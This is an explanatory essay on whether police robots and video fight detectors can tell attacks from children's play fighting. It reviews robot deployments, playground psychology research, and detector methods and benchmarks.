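# Police robots: telling an attack from play fighting, and giving a warning before force

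## What police robots do now, and the decision in question

A police robot is a machine that police or security staff use among the public and that can sense, speak or act, with or without a remote operator. Some roll on wheels, some walk on two or four legs, and some fly. Most patrol and film. It would be much harder for a robot to come across two people grappling and work out whether one of them needs help.

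Take a park on a summer afternoon. Two children are wrestling on the grass. One has the other pinned and is throwing punches that may or may not land, the one underneath is yelling, and a patrol robot comes round the path with both of them in view of its cameras. Probably this is play fighting: wrestling, chasing and mock blows that all sides enjoy and none intends to hurt. (Researchers also call it rough-and-tumble play.) But a real beating can look much the same from twenty metres away. Before the robot does anything except roll past, its software, or a person watching its video, has to answer five questions:

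1. Is this harm, or a game?
2. If it is harm, who is doing it? The aggressor is the person who starts or keeps up the harmful contact. The other child may be a victim or may be hitting back in self-defence, and a third may only be trying to pull them apart.
3. Should the robot speak? It could make an announcement, stating what it is, on whose authority it acts and what it wants. It could also ask the children to stop moving, which is a freeze request.
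4. Did they respond? They might stop, carry on, run away or not hear.
5. May anyone use force, and who decides that?

If the robot misjudges a situation early on, its later judgments become less reliable. For example, if it orders two playing children to freeze and they take it as a joke, its log will show two people who refused to comply.

No known robot works through all five questions, but many machines handle one or two, and a few handle more.

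### Patrols, cameras and emergency calls

Most police robots leave judgment to people. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari sort the machines by how much they do without a human. An operator drives a bomb-disposal robot by remote control almost the whole time. With other robots, the operator picks a destination, watches the robot's progress and can take over. Some need only a general goal, such as patrolling a site, and carry it out unsupervised. A robot can also be more autonomous in one task than in another, so one that steers itself may still need a person for everything else. Some robots have software that flags simple events, such as an open window or a person in a restricted area. A programmer can define these events in advance, and detecting them doesn't require judging what people intend.

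The best-known walking model is Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use it, according to company data in Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). Those teams deal with explosives and sieges, where the danger is usually clear before the robot arrives. Working in crowds is more like having to tell an attack from play fighting in a park. The Mexican city of Guadalupe, near Monterrey, planned to use robot dogs with live video and spoken commands during the 2026 football World Cup, according to the OECD's *AI Robot Dogs to Assist Police During 2026 FIFA World Cup* (2026).

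Police in Chula Vista, California, began launching drones to emergency calls from the roof of their headquarters in 2018, and by 2023 the programme had responded to more than 16,000 calls, as Isaacs and colleagues reported. Operators fly the drones from a control room and tell officers on the ground what the video shows. Oceanside, also in California, is adding two drones after a trial that halved response times for top-priority calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). The benefit comes from getting a camera to the scene early, but the person watching the video still has to decide whether two people are fighting.

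Driverless patrol cars follow the same pattern. Dubai introduced them in residential areas in October 2023, and Beijing began tests in January 2024. When a Dubai car's sensors detect something that may need a closer look, the car alerts the police command centre, according to Police Chief Magazine's *AI on Patrol*. The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida has a driverless vehicle with thermal imaging that can launch a drone, Police1 reported. In October 2026 the police chief of Raleigh, North Carolina, proposed driverless patrol cars for the city's downtown. They would follow preset routes and stream live video to the department's crime center, according to *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (Wardwell and Wilkinson, 2026). Raleigh is still exploring the plan.

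### The traffic robots of Hangzhou

The nearest thing to the sequence in the park is happening at road junctions in China, where the eastern city of Hangzhou put 15 robots on traffic duty on 1 May 2026. Each is 1.88 metres tall, wears a police cap and a reflective vest, and rolls on four wheels. People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes a rider who had stopped too far forward. A robot told him over its loudspeaker, "The gentleman in black, your vehicle has gone past the stop line." It asked him to back up and thanked him, and he moved at once. If a rider ignores three reminders, the system files the evidence and sends it to a warning centre at the city's traffic police. *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) notes that enforcement stays with human officers.

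A machine on a public street already detects a traffic offence, speaks to the person involved, checks whether that person complied, repeats the request and then hands the case to people. According to figures from their maker, SUPCON, in AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), the robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings by August, and nearly 50 of them were working in about eight cities. SUPCON also says they helped cut helmetless riding and stop-line crossing by more than 40 per cent. Reuters, which produced the story, could not verify the numbers, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not answer its questions.

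SUPCON says its violation recognition is more than 95 per cent accurate. Even if that is right, it is poor evidence that a robot could tell whether wrestling children are playing. A camera can usually show whether a rider is wearing a helmet, but a single frame of video can't show whether the child on the ground is enjoying himself. The stakes are also lower in traffic enforcement, where a rider who gets a mistaken reminder about a stop line loses a few seconds.

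Walking robots have since joined the wheeled ones. On 1 November 2026, humanoid robots from the company DEEP Robotics patrolled around a sports centre at the Hangzhou Marathon, which had 36,000 runners, and broadcast safety advice to the crowd (Zhang, 2026, *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*). The events they detected were again traffic ones, such as pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles cutting in. Zhang also mentions the H2-X, a humanoid that another Chinese company, Unitree, unveiled in October. Unitree suggests that it could shield a person from an attack, but the robot would first need to detect the attack and identify whom to shield.

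### Patrol robots in the United States

American patrol robots have a longer and worse record. In 2026 Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, searched news reports and contacted contract holders, and found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015. At least 13 of them have ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, which published the count with Proof News. Both numbers are minimums, since the search could easily have missed private contracts that never made the news. Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company, had the most contracts and most of the cancellations. Its main outdoor model is the K5, an egg-shaped, wheeled robot about as tall as a short adult.

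Dublin, a city outside Columbus, Ohio, retired its K5 in May 2026, less than ten months into a two-year pilot. The city said that the robot, DubBot, "did not fully meet our operational needs". It had identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… cop out* adds that it generated no police reports. That article places the robot in a parking garage, while 404 Media places it in a downtown park. These results don't show whether DubBot missed crimes or hardly any happened in front of it, and the second is quite possible for one robot in one suburb.

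Contracts ended for other reasons too. Salem, Oregon, stopped a three-month trial of Daxbot robots because it ran out of money for them. San Antonio's airport tried a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024 and then turned down a $21,000 lease. The airport's spokesperson said the robot had trouble finding its way around. A door alarm is a far simpler cue than a scuffle, but the spokesperson said the robot did not respond efficiently when an alarm sounded.

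People do not always obey a robot's orders. In Tempe, Arizona, a Daxbot ordered an onlooker to "leave the premises", but the onlooker outwitted it, and a video of the episode was shown on *America's Funniest Home Videos*. Adam Pioth, who posted the video, told Proof News that the robots later no longer shouted about trespassing and just stopped, looked at him and rolled slowly on.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can do "miserably" outside their training data. She did not expect this to change soon for security robots. She was making a general remark, not reporting a measurement. AI models have also improved so quickly that a patrol robot from 2019 or 2024 is weak evidence of what a new one could recognise. The older robots are better evidence of what happens after somebody recognises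 a fight, because an alert still has to reach a person who can act on it.

### Huntington Park, 2019

That step failed in Huntington Park, a city just southeast of downtown Los Angeles, as NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reports. The police department had leased a K5 to patrol Salt Lake Park, with the word "POLICE" on its body and the official name HP RoboCop. When a fight broke out in the car park, a visitor, Cogo Guebara, ran to the robot and pushed its emergency alert button. The robot told her to "step out of the way". She kept pushing the button, and crouched in front of the camera because she thought the robot might want to see her face, but neither worked.

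Rudy Espericuta, who was with her, called 911. About 15 minutes later, the fight was over and a woman left on a stretcher with a bleeding cut on her head. Meanwhile, the robot continued along its route, humming a tune and occasionally pausing to ask visitors to keep the park clean.

The button was not yet connected to the police. Its calls and the robot's live video went to Knightscope, and officers could not see the video. The police chief, Cosme Lozano, told NBC News that the department did not advertise those features because the programme was new. But the park had no sign explaining the robot, and people could reasonably expect a large button on a machine marked "POLICE" to call the police.

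Guebara had already done the hard part by seeing the fight, judging it to be real and going for help. The robot responded only with a phrase that sounds like a stock line for people blocking its path. Better fight detection would not have fixed this, because a correct alarm would have gone over the same line to the same company.

Knightscope's executive vice president, Stacey Stephens, told NBC News that public uncertainty about what the robots can do helps them deter crime. Someone who thinks a robot is very powerful may go elsewhere. That uncertainty may be useful if the robot only moves around and films, but people who hear a robot give a warning need to know who is behind it and what will happen next. The uncertainty was also a problem for Guebara, who wrongly assumed that the button worked. Children in the park followed the robot, high-fived it and hugged it, so the two wrestlers on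 the grass might well take its first words as part of the fun.

### Which parts exist

Police robots can already speak to people and check whether they have obeyed, at least when obeying means moving a bike behind a painted line. Robots in Hangzhou and Dubai can hand a case over to people, while the Huntington Park department was still trying to set this up. Software that looks for fights also exists, mostly for fixed cameras. Its makers call it violence detection. A violence detector takes video or sound and returns a score for how likely it is to show violence.

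The rest is hypothetical, since none of the patrol robots described above is reported to judge whether a struggle is a game, identify the aggressor, or ask two people to freeze and then read their reaction. Human officers handle any use of force, apart from rare cases in which police have armed a robot.

### Two ways of being wrong

Suppose someone puts an attack detector on the park robot, and over a summer the robot passes 100 pairs of people grappling. Two of the pairs are real attacks and 98 are play. (The numbers are invented.) The detector flags one of the attacks and five of the playful pairs.

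The attack the detector missed is a false negative. The five playful pairs it flagged are false positives, meaning harmless behaviour flagged as an attack. The base rate is the share of all observed physical contact that is an attack, here 2 in 100. The detector classified 94 of the 100 pairs correctly, but five of its six alarms were false.

A detector that never flagged anything would be useless, but it would score higher on that measure, with 98 right out of 100. A single accuracy figure, such as SUPCON's 95 per cent, is therefore not enough to judge whether a robot is fit for the park. That judgement requires knowing how many attacks the robot misses, how many games it interrupts and how common attacks are where it patrols.

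The two errors also harm different people. A false negative leaves an attacked child without help, and bystanders may assume that the robot has called somebody. In a false positive, a police robot orders two friends to stop playing. The harm is small if the robot apologises and leaves, but much larger if an officer is already on the way, expecting an assault.

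## How people tell play fighting from real fighting

An adult who walks past the two children wrestling in the park can usually judge within seconds whether they are playing or fighting. Psychologists have studied how people make this judgment for decades, mostly by filming school playgrounds and asking people what they saw. Smith and StGeorge (2022), in *Play fighting (rough-and-tumble play) in children*, report broad agreement on five signs of play: a playful face and voice, restraint, role reversal, an invitation at the start, and staying together at the end.

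A wrestling hold alone doesn't show whether people are playing or fighting seriously. Children in a game try to push each other over and hold each other down, and people in a serious fight try to do the same, according to *Play fighting revisited* (2024), a review of play in humans and other animals.

### The five cues

The face is the quickest cue. A smile or a "play face" (the relaxed, open-mouthed look of a child in a game) can show in the first second of video if the camera is close enough and the child is facing it. Children who are wrestling often have their faces hidden in each other's shoulders or in the grass. A robot with a microphone could listen for laughter instead, but one child's laughter doesn't show that the other is enjoying the fight.

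Expressions also change during a game. In rough play between fathers and children, Smith and StGeorge describe moments of frustration, fear or anger that usually pass quickly. If they don't, the game ends. A single frame of an angry face could therefore come from a friendly game. Cordoni and Norscia (2024), in *Nuancing 'Emotional' Social Play*, go further and argue that play can begin in tension and does not always involve positive emotion, though much of their evidence comes from other mammals.

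Restraint means that the players hold back, and it matters from the first blow. A camera can record how fast a fist moves, roughly where it lands and how the other child reacts, but it cannot measure force. From a bad angle, a punch that stops short looks like one that connects. *When is a fight not a fight?*, a Tes article for teachers, advises checking whether the blows are landing, since children can look ferocious without touching each other.

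Speed is a less useful sign of a real fight than force. In *Play fighting at the playground* (2025), an interview study with 56 Portuguese preschoolers, some children described play fighting as fast, some as slow and some as a mixture of both. A detector that reacts to quick movement could therefore mistake play for an attack. A few of the children said that in a real fight people hit hard and aim for forbidden places, such as the stomach or the mouth. A camera is more likely to record where a blow lands than how much it hurts.

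What happens just after a blow can be even more telling. Degus, which are South American rodents, kick each other so hard in play that the victim can go flying, and up to that point the bout looks just like a serious fight. According to *Play fighting revisited*, a serious fighter then runs in to bite, while a playing one usually lets its partner recover. Children may not behave like degus, but a robot could check whether the child on top presses on when the other is helpless or waits for him to get up.

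Role reversal is probably the easiest cue to film. The child on top ends up underneath, or the chaser becomes the chased, and because whole bodies change places, a camera can follow the reversal from a distance and without sound. A stronger player may also handicap himself, as fathers do to give a small child a chance of winning. But reversals take time, so not seeing one in ten seconds means little. Researchers once thought that playing animals followed a "50:50 rule", with each side winning half the time. Later observations showed that the turns are often uneven, although completely one-sided play relationships tend not to last. Reversals don't prove that a bout is playful either, since a person who fends off a real attack may hit back and start winning.

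The invitation to play comes before any contact, so a patrol robot that arrives mid-bout has already missed it. A fixed camera may have recorded it, but recordings often lack what a careful observer needs, such as sound if the invitation was spoken. *Affiliation as a Social Tension Buffer in the Aftermath of Street Fights* (Pighini, Norscia and colleagues, 2026) started with nearly 2,900 incidents that police cameras in Amsterdam had recorded without sound, and ended up with 30 usable clips. Each clip had to have a clear picture, show the conflict from beginning to end and keep bystanders in view. The study therefore shows how rarely street video captures all of this, but not how often cameras miss the start.

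People usually stay together after a play fight and tend to part after a real one. This is easy to see, but only once the bout is over, so it can't help a robot decide whether to step in. It could help the robot correct its log or call off an officer. The camera also has to keep track of who is who, because two people standing close together afterwards may be a victim and a stranger. Pighini and colleagues note from earlier video research that bystanders sometimes comfort the victim of a street fight.

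Tes adds that a real fight quickly gathers an audience of other children, while play fights are too ordinary to attract much interest. A camera can detect a crowd within seconds of its forming, but the robot might make this cue unreliable by drawing a crowd itself, as the one in Huntington Park did.

### How often people get it right

Most children think they can tell play fighting from real fighting, but they find the difference harder to explain. *Play fighting at the playground* cites a 1991 study by Costabile and colleagues in which 90 to 94 per cent of primary school pupils thought they could tell a play fight from a serious one. Among preschoolers the figure was 69 per cent. These figures are the children's opinions of their own ability. The Portuguese researchers showed their 56 preschoolers short videos of play fighting, then interviewed them in groups of four. Twelve could not name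 any difference from real fighting, only one mentioned facial expression, and none mentioned taking turns at winning.

Tests with video give a better idea of accuracy. Boulton (1993), in *A Comparison of Adults' and Children's Abilities*, showed 44 adults a tape that children of 8 and 11 had already judged. Most adults read the episodes the same way as most children. All 20 men and 22 of the 24 women agreed with the standard reading significantly more often than chance. The adults made fewer errors than the 8-year-olds and about as many as the 11-year-olds, so children seem to have most of this skill before they leave primary school.

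The men were more likely to mistake an attack for play (a false negative), and the women were more likely to mistake play for an attack. Experience may explain part of this difference. *Seeking Balance in Motion*, a review of free play in early childhood, reports that women find it harder to tell play fighting from real fighting, particularly if they never play-fought themselves. If a police force has people watch the robot's video, its choice of staff would therefore affect which errors are more common, probably without the force realizing it.

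Playground supervisors were only moderately good at telling play fighting from real fighting in Boulton's (1996) *Lunchtime supervisors' attitudes towards playful fighting*. The study had 72 supervisors judge ten video episodes, and Boulton determined the correct answers by asking the children in the video and using an experienced researcher's ratings. The supervisors misjudged more than one in four episodes, while guessing would have got about half wrong, and they mistook attacks for play more often than the reverse. After a short training session on the cues, they missed significantly fewer attacks. That alone doesn't prove that they had become better judges, because they would also have missed fewer attacks if they had simply become more suspicious.

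Even teachers, who know the children and can ask them what is going on, have trouble telling play fighting from real fighting. Schäfer and Smith (1996), in *Teachers' perceptions of play fighting and real fighting in primary school*, gave 30 teachers a questionnaire and then showed 20 filmed episodes to them and to 20 children aged five to seven. Teachers and children tended to agree about the filmed episodes, and the teachers named a wider range of cues. But the teachers said that in daily school life they had trouble telling the two apart on about a third of occasions. Sometimes the children gave them false information, and sometimes the teachers had missed part of a complicated sequence. A patrol robot would have both problems more often than a teacher does, because it arrives after the fight has started and has no prior knowledge of the people involved.

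Some of the evidence is available only to the players. Smith, Smees and Pellegrini (2004), in *Play fighting and real fighting*, filmed children aged five to eight and showed the bouts to those who had taken part and others who had not. Participants used more criteria, and more informative ones, such as the rules of the game. Their advantage was greatest right after the bout, and some of it remained a week later. An onlooker may not know, for example, that one boy is playing a zombie and that zombies have to be held down for a count of ten, which would explain why the other children are pinning him.

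### How often play turns into a fight

The teachers in Schäfer and Smith's study thought that nearly a third of play fights would turn into real ones. Researchers who watch playgrounds find far fewer. Smith (2016), in *Children's play, learning and development*, puts the figure for primary school at about 1 per cent, and *Play fighting at the playground* cites older work with a figure of about 0.3 per cent.

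Peter Smith, who co-wrote the teacher study, suggested a reason to Tes. Teachers may be thinking of a few troublemakers, who account for a disproportionate share of the fights that turn nasty. Tes was reporting on 44 Sheffield boys aged six to eight, among whom 1 per cent of play fights became serious. (The article gives the teachers' estimate as 30 per cent of *real* fights starting in play, which is a different quantity. Both could be true at once if play fights are common and real ones rare.)

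The low figures come from a small group of researchers, and Smith wrote or co-wrote several of the works. They also come largely from schools, where most of the children know each other and an adult is usually nearby. Even so, the gap between 1 per cent and 30 per cent is too wide for these limitations to explain. A robot that has watched a game begin among young children has good reason not to intervene.

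The escalation rate is less reassuring when a robot comes upon a struggle already under way. The rate excludes fights that were hostile from the start, so it doesn't show how often grappling in general is an attack. The teachers believed play fights were only about twice as common as real ones, but outside observers disagree with teachers about that too.

### Where the boundary blurs

Play among the Sheffield boys tended to turn nasty when one boy accidentally hurt his opponent, or when a troublemaker provoked the other boy on purpose. Most accidents probably end well. When asked how they restart a game, the Portuguese preschoolers mentioned telling a joke, apologising, or just getting up and carrying on. A yelp followed by a pause can therefore lead to a fight or to an apology, and a robot that intervenes during the pause may interrupt the apology.

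Some children's play fights are much more likely to turn real than the average suggests. Smith and StGeorge cite work by Pellegrini that found this among "rejected" children, meaning those whom many classmates say they like least. *What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?*, a systematic review, describes the same contrast between rejected and popular children, although its few studies of rough play and aggression disagree on other points. A teacher may know which children are rejected, but a passing robot would need records identifying them, and few parents would accept such records in exchange for better fight detection.

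Smith and StGeorge explain that cues of play such as restraint and role reversal become less obvious in adolescence, and that one teenager may use the conventions of play to show that he is stronger than the other. Smith also reports that play is more likely to escalate by early adolescence, but gives no rate. *Ontogenetic Trajectories of Chimpanzee Social Play*, which compares young apes with children, reports that up to about age 11, play turns into fighting mostly because a child lacks social skills, whereas adolescents may manipulate the situation deliberately.

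Such a bout may not have a correct label. If one boy is establishing his rank while the other is still trying to play, it is no longer a game they both enjoy, but it may not be an attack either. The anthropologist Douglas Fry, whom Smith and StGeorge quote, sees restraint in these contests too, and argues that they settle dominance with much less danger than an all-out fight. A robot could be overreacting if it ordered both boys to freeze, but if it rolled past, it could leave one of them to a humiliation he did not agree to.

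Bullies can exploit the same uncertainty. A boy who is holding another down can fake the playful face and voice by grinning and calling it a game. His victim may be too frightened to contradict him or to walk away afterwards, so staying together isn't a reliable cue either. An observer should therefore look for the cues in each person separately, especially in the one being hit, whose face is often hidden from the camera.

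### Race and the reading of ambiguous acts

When the cues don't show whether a fight is real, observers rely on assumptions. In *Racial and behavioral cues in Black and White children's perceptions of ambiguously aggressive acts*, Sagar and Schofield (1980) showed 40 Black and 40 White sixth-grade boys (aged about 11 or 12) a range of ambiguous behaviours by Black and White figures. Both groups rated the behaviours as more mean and threatening when the perpetrator was Black. They also rated Black figures as stronger, whether the figures performed the act or received it. White boys were more likely than Black boys to see a threat in acts without physical contact.

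The boys' ratings of the figures' personal characteristics depended mostly on what each figure did, not on his race. The bias came earlier, when the boys interpreted the act. This is worrying for play fighting because the adults in Boulton's 1993 study often explained their choices by what they thought the children intended, and stereotypes can most easily affect judgments of intent.

This is a single experiment, done with schoolboys more than 45 years ago, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a police control room today. Research on surveillance staff helps little in estimating this. In Peng, Burling and colleagues (2024), *Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze of expert and novice viewers*, all the viewers were white, as were most of the people on screen.

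### Judging from a few seconds of video

The playground tapes showed whole episodes, but a robot's operator may see only a few seconds. Two experiments show how people manage with such short footage. In *Experience has a limited effect on humans' ability to predict the outcome*, Donnier, Kovács and colleagues (2020) cut videos of pairs of children into clips of two to five seconds, with sound but no intelligible speech, that ended just before the interaction. The 77 participants predicted whether the outcome would be aggressive, playful or neutral. They were right about 68 per cent of the time for aggressive outcomes and did similarly on the others, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

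When people failed to foresee aggression, 88 per cent of their wrong answers were "neutral" and only 12 per cent "playful". Playful clips led to more false alarms, since about half of the wrong answers for them were "aggressive". People with long experience of children were more confident but no more accurate. Confidence in general did not go with better performance, so an operator's certainty is not in itself a reason to send an officer.

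The wording of the question may also matter. Epperlein, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Context and prediction matter for the interpretation of social interactions across species*, showed the same kind of clips to 92 adults, asking half to classify the situation and half to predict what would happen next. Those who classified the situation recognised play between children in about 70 per cent of trials but did no better than chance on aggression between children. Those who predicted the outcome did better than chance on aggression. It isn't clear why, but it would be easy to test whether a robot's operator judges better when asked "What will happen next?" than when asked "Is this a fight?"

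Professional surveillance staff have at most a modest advantage over novices. *Predicting when a crime is about to take place on CCTV* (Jarrett, 2010) describes a study in which 12 experienced operators watched 24 clips of 15 seconds, half of which stopped just before a crime such as violence or vandalism. The operators were right 55.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and novices did just as well. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison of 50 professionals with 50 novices that also found no difference. But in *Experience in judging intent to harm modulates parahippocampal activity*, Petrini, McAleer and colleagues tested 15 operators and 15 novices on 16-second clips and, according to Peng and colleagues, found that the operators were more sensitive to harmful intent.

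These short clips all end before anybody strikes, so they test how well viewers predict what happens next. The robot in the park has a somewhat easier task because the grappling has already started and it can watch the blows. But five seconds of silent video won't include laughter, the invitation to play or how the fight ends, and may not show the children swapping roles. The robot may see only one face and roughly how hard the punches are. Even the supervisors, who saw much more, misjudged over a quarter of their episodes. Such a clip can justify a closer look, but it can't establish that a child is under attack. Watching for another twenty seconds might show the children swapping roles or one of them trying to get away, but if it is an attack, the child could be punched throughout that time.

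## How a fight detector works, and what its test scores mean

Like the viewers in those experiments, fight detectors work from a few seconds of video, usually without sound. A clip scores higher the more closely it resembles the violent clips in the detector's training data. Published accuracies often exceed 90 per cent, well above what Boulton's playground supervisors managed. But the supervisors had to tell attacks from play fights, whereas many of the detectors only had to tell fights from people walking, talking or sitting.

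### One clip, step by step

Suppose the robot in the park films the two wrestling children for five seconds. First, a program called a person detector draws a rectangle (a bounding box) around everyone it finds in each frame. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame and gives each person a number, so that child 1 in the first frame is still child 1 in the last.

Wrestling makes tracking hard. *A Video-Based DT–SVM School Violence Detecting Algorithm* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes how two people who touch end up inside a single box. In *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?*, Ganesh (2026) ran a tracker over 165 surveillance videos. In 30 of them, it found no usable pair of people in any frame. Many of those 30 may have shown one person or nobody, but two were among the 15 violent videos. If the tracker merges the children or swaps their numbers, the software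 loses track of who is on top, and later steps may be unable to use role reversal as a cue.

Next, the software has to describe what the people are doing. The simplest description uses only the boxes. Ganesh reduces each frame to seven numbers:

- how many people there are
- the smallest distance between any two of them
- the average distance
- the fastest rate at which two people are closing in on each other
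- how directly one is moving towards another
- the largest overlap between two boxes
- the highest relative speed

Distances are in body heights, so zooming in doesn't change them. For the children on the grass, the distance is close to zero and the boxes overlap almost completely, whether this is a game or a beating. The numbers also don't record which child is which, so they barely change when the children swap places. If the children stayed together afterwards, the distance would stay short, but only a clip that lasts that long would show this.

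A richer description uses body joints. A pose estimator marks up to 17 points on each person, such as the wrists, elbows and hips, and the software calculates angles and speeds from them. Aparicio Borjas, Elías Nieto and colleagues (2026), in *Human Activity Recognition Method for Moderate Violence Detection*, use this method to detect pushes. For three points A, B and C, with B in the middle, the angle at B is

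θ = arccos( (BA · BC) / (|BA| |BC|) ).

A push tends to tilt the torso and stretch out the arms, which changes the angles. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, uses these angles to label the movement as a push or as normal. The system flagged 9 per cent of normal movement as pushing when the camera was close to the people, and 31 per cent when it was high above a street. Each of the three sets had only 42 to 90 clips. A friendly shove would probably produce much the same angles as a hostile one.

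Aparicio Borjas and colleagues discard the points on the head and face, and Ganesh notes that face points are unreliable at the resolution of surveillance video. Without usable face points, a detector can't pick up the play face. It has a better chance of picking up restraint, because Ganesh also tried measuring how close one person's wrist comes to the other's head or torso. From a good angle, that measurement could separate a punch that lands from one that stops short.

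Other detectors skip these measurements and feed the images themselves to a neural network. *Vi-SAFE* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the regions that contain people. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues, 2026) takes 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip and shrinks them to 224 by 224 pixels. In a five-second clip, the frames are roughly a third of a second apart, so a quick jab can fall between two of them. A face 30 pixels wide in a full-HD picture shrinks to three or four pixels, which is too few to show a smile.

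*Efficient Human Violence Recognition for Surveillance in Real Time* (Huillcen Baca, Palomino Valdivia and Gutierrez Caceres, 2024) describes software that subtracts each frame from the next, so that everything standing still turns black, and later removes the colour, leaving mostly movement. The design relies on the assumption that violence involves rapid motion. This is often true, but the Portuguese preschoolers described play fighting as fast too.

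A temporal network then combines the frames in order, because a raised arm means little without the frames before and after it. Vi-SAFE's network divides the clip into segments and takes a frame or a short snippet from each. The result is a list of features, G. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

z = W·G + b, and score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

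A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. If the score exceeds a threshold someone has chosen, the system raises an alarm. In the design by Coşkun and colleagues, an alarm only saves and encrypts the clip, and a majority of an appointed group must approve before anyone can watch it.

Such a network could learn a subtle cue, such as a player pausing to let his partner get up. But training adjusts the weights only to separate the violent clips from the harmless ones. If the harmless clips contain no play fighting, training does not push the network to learn what play looks like. Multimodal models, which answer questions about a video in words, work differently.

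### Where the harmless clips come from

The study by Ye and colleagues shows how much depends on this choice. They found no public dataset of school violence, so they had volunteers take turns playing bully and victim, with the victim in protective gear. This gave them 12,448 frames of violence. Another 12,448 frames showed either daily activities, including walking, running and campus sports, or nobody moving. Their system classified 97.6 per cent correctly. It missed 3.2 per cent of the violence and raised false alarms on 1.7 per cent of the harmless activity.

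Some of its rules are very simple. For example, the system labels a frame as violence if a moving shape covers more than 40,000 pixels. Two people who grab each other merge into one large shape, so the rule works well for telling them from people walking apart, but it would work badly on two friends hugging near the camera. The rule also depends on how far away people are, and Ye and colleagues left distant people out. As a robot rolled towards a scene, the same children would cover more and more pixels until they crossed the limit.

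The way the data was split may also have raised the score. Ye and colleagues divided the data into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. Unless they kept all the frames from one scene in the same part, the training data contained near-copies of the test images. The result dates from 2020, and the methods were simple even then. It matters mainly because a score of 97.6 per cent could be taken to mean that a robot can tell an attack from play fighting in the park.

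Researchers at an Italian university tackled false alarms more directly by using hard negatives, which are harmless examples chosen because they look like violence. *A dataset for automatic violence detection in videos* (Bianculli, Falcionelli and colleagues, 2020) describes their collection, AIRTLab, which has 230 violent and 120 harmless clips. In the harmless clips, the actors greet each other 33 times, hug 16 times and give six high fives. They also jump, wave their hands and shake hands. These clips make it harder for a detector to succeed by reacting to any quick movement or contact.

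Two cameras filmed each performance, so the collection's 350 clips show only 175 performances, all in the same room. The harmless actions don't include wrestling, chasing or mock punches. Hugs are useful hard negatives (harmless actions that resemble violence), but they last only seconds and don't involve pinning anyone to the floor.

The actors in AIRTLab's violent clips had agreed to take part. They held back their kicks and punches so as not to hurt anyone, and hit each other with a cane wrapped in bubble wrap. Apart from the lack of fun, this is close to the definition of play fighting, yet the clips are labeled "violent". A detector trained on them could learn to treat pulled punches as a sign of an attack, when the robot needs to treat them as a sign of play. Adding more clips of hugs to the training data would not solve this problem. None of these studies seems to have measured the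 size of this effect.

*Bus Violence* (Ciampi, Foszner and colleagues, 2022) has the same problem, and its harmless clips are easier to tell from the violent ones. It contains 1,400 clips of ten actors on a moving bus. In half of them, the actors fight, kick the equipment or snatch things from each other. In the other half, they sit, stand or walk, so a detector could tell the two halves apart by picking up any struggle at all.

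The most relevant recent collection for children is *CABAD* (Ali, Islam and colleagues, 2025), which contains 900 videos of child aggression from open platforms. It sorts them into hitting, pushing, throwing objects, breaking objects, kicking surfaces and slamming doors. The team's model beats others by up to 20.9 per cent in accuracy. But all six classes are aggressive, so a model only has to recognise which kind of aggression a video shows, and could score well without being able to tell a friendly push from an aggressive one.

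### One false alarm in 87 videos

VioPeru is the most useful of the older datasets because its footage is real and its makers looked closely at false positives. Huillcen Baca and colleagues obtained street-camera recordings from three Peruvian municipalities, whose security staff picked out the violent scenes. The researchers cut 140 five-second violent clips, then took 140 harmless clips from the same kind of recording, just before the violence began.

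This is a much fairer comparison than clips of people sitting on a bus, and a harder one, because the street, the camera and often the people are the same in both classes. The detector flagged 15 of the collection's 140 harmless clips, even though it had trained on most of them.

Huillcen Baca and colleagues then tested the detector on 87 new videos of ordinary street life, by day and by night, with and without crowds. It raised one false alarm, for a scene in which two people were talking, one fell, and the other tried to hold them up. The researchers say the scene could confuse a human viewer too, and conclude that the system would need very little human involvement.

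That conclusion goes too far. At five seconds each, 87 videos last about seven minutes. An hour of video contains 720 such clips, so one error in 87 would mean about eight false alarms an hour from a single camera. The real rate could easily be several times higher or lower, because this estimate rests on a single error. More importantly for the park, the false alarm came from one of the rare moments when two people in the street were grabbing at each other. A robot that passes people wrestling will encounter many such moments.

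The detector's errors on harmless clips in the main collection are also what one would expect from a system that treats rapid movement as the main sign of violence. It labelled as violent a clip of two girls playing with their hands, filmed from far away in low resolution, and another of a person knocking insistently on a door. It also missed a crowd preparing to confront the police, because nobody was moving quickly. These are only a few examples that the researchers chose to describe.

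### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

Detectors have improved since then, at least on the standard tests. The best-known test is RWF-2000, a set of 2,000 five-second surveillance clips, half of which show fights. *FuseMamba-VD* (Senadeera, Rauf and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.5 per cent accuracy on RWF-2000 and 99.75 per cent on Real-Life Violence Situations, a similar-sized set of YouTube clips. The researchers also pooled four datasets and removed a duplicate video, and their model got 95.85 per cent right on the combined set.

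The same design scores 74.13 per cent on a newer dataset called DVD. About 58 per cent of the test clips are harmless, so a program that labelled every clip "harmless" would score about 58 per cent. Kollias, Senadeera and colleagues (2025, *DVD*) built the dataset to correct faults they saw in older ones, including staged fights, an artificially even split between violent and harmless clips, and too few confusing scenes such as high fives. They labelled 500 long videos frame by frame.

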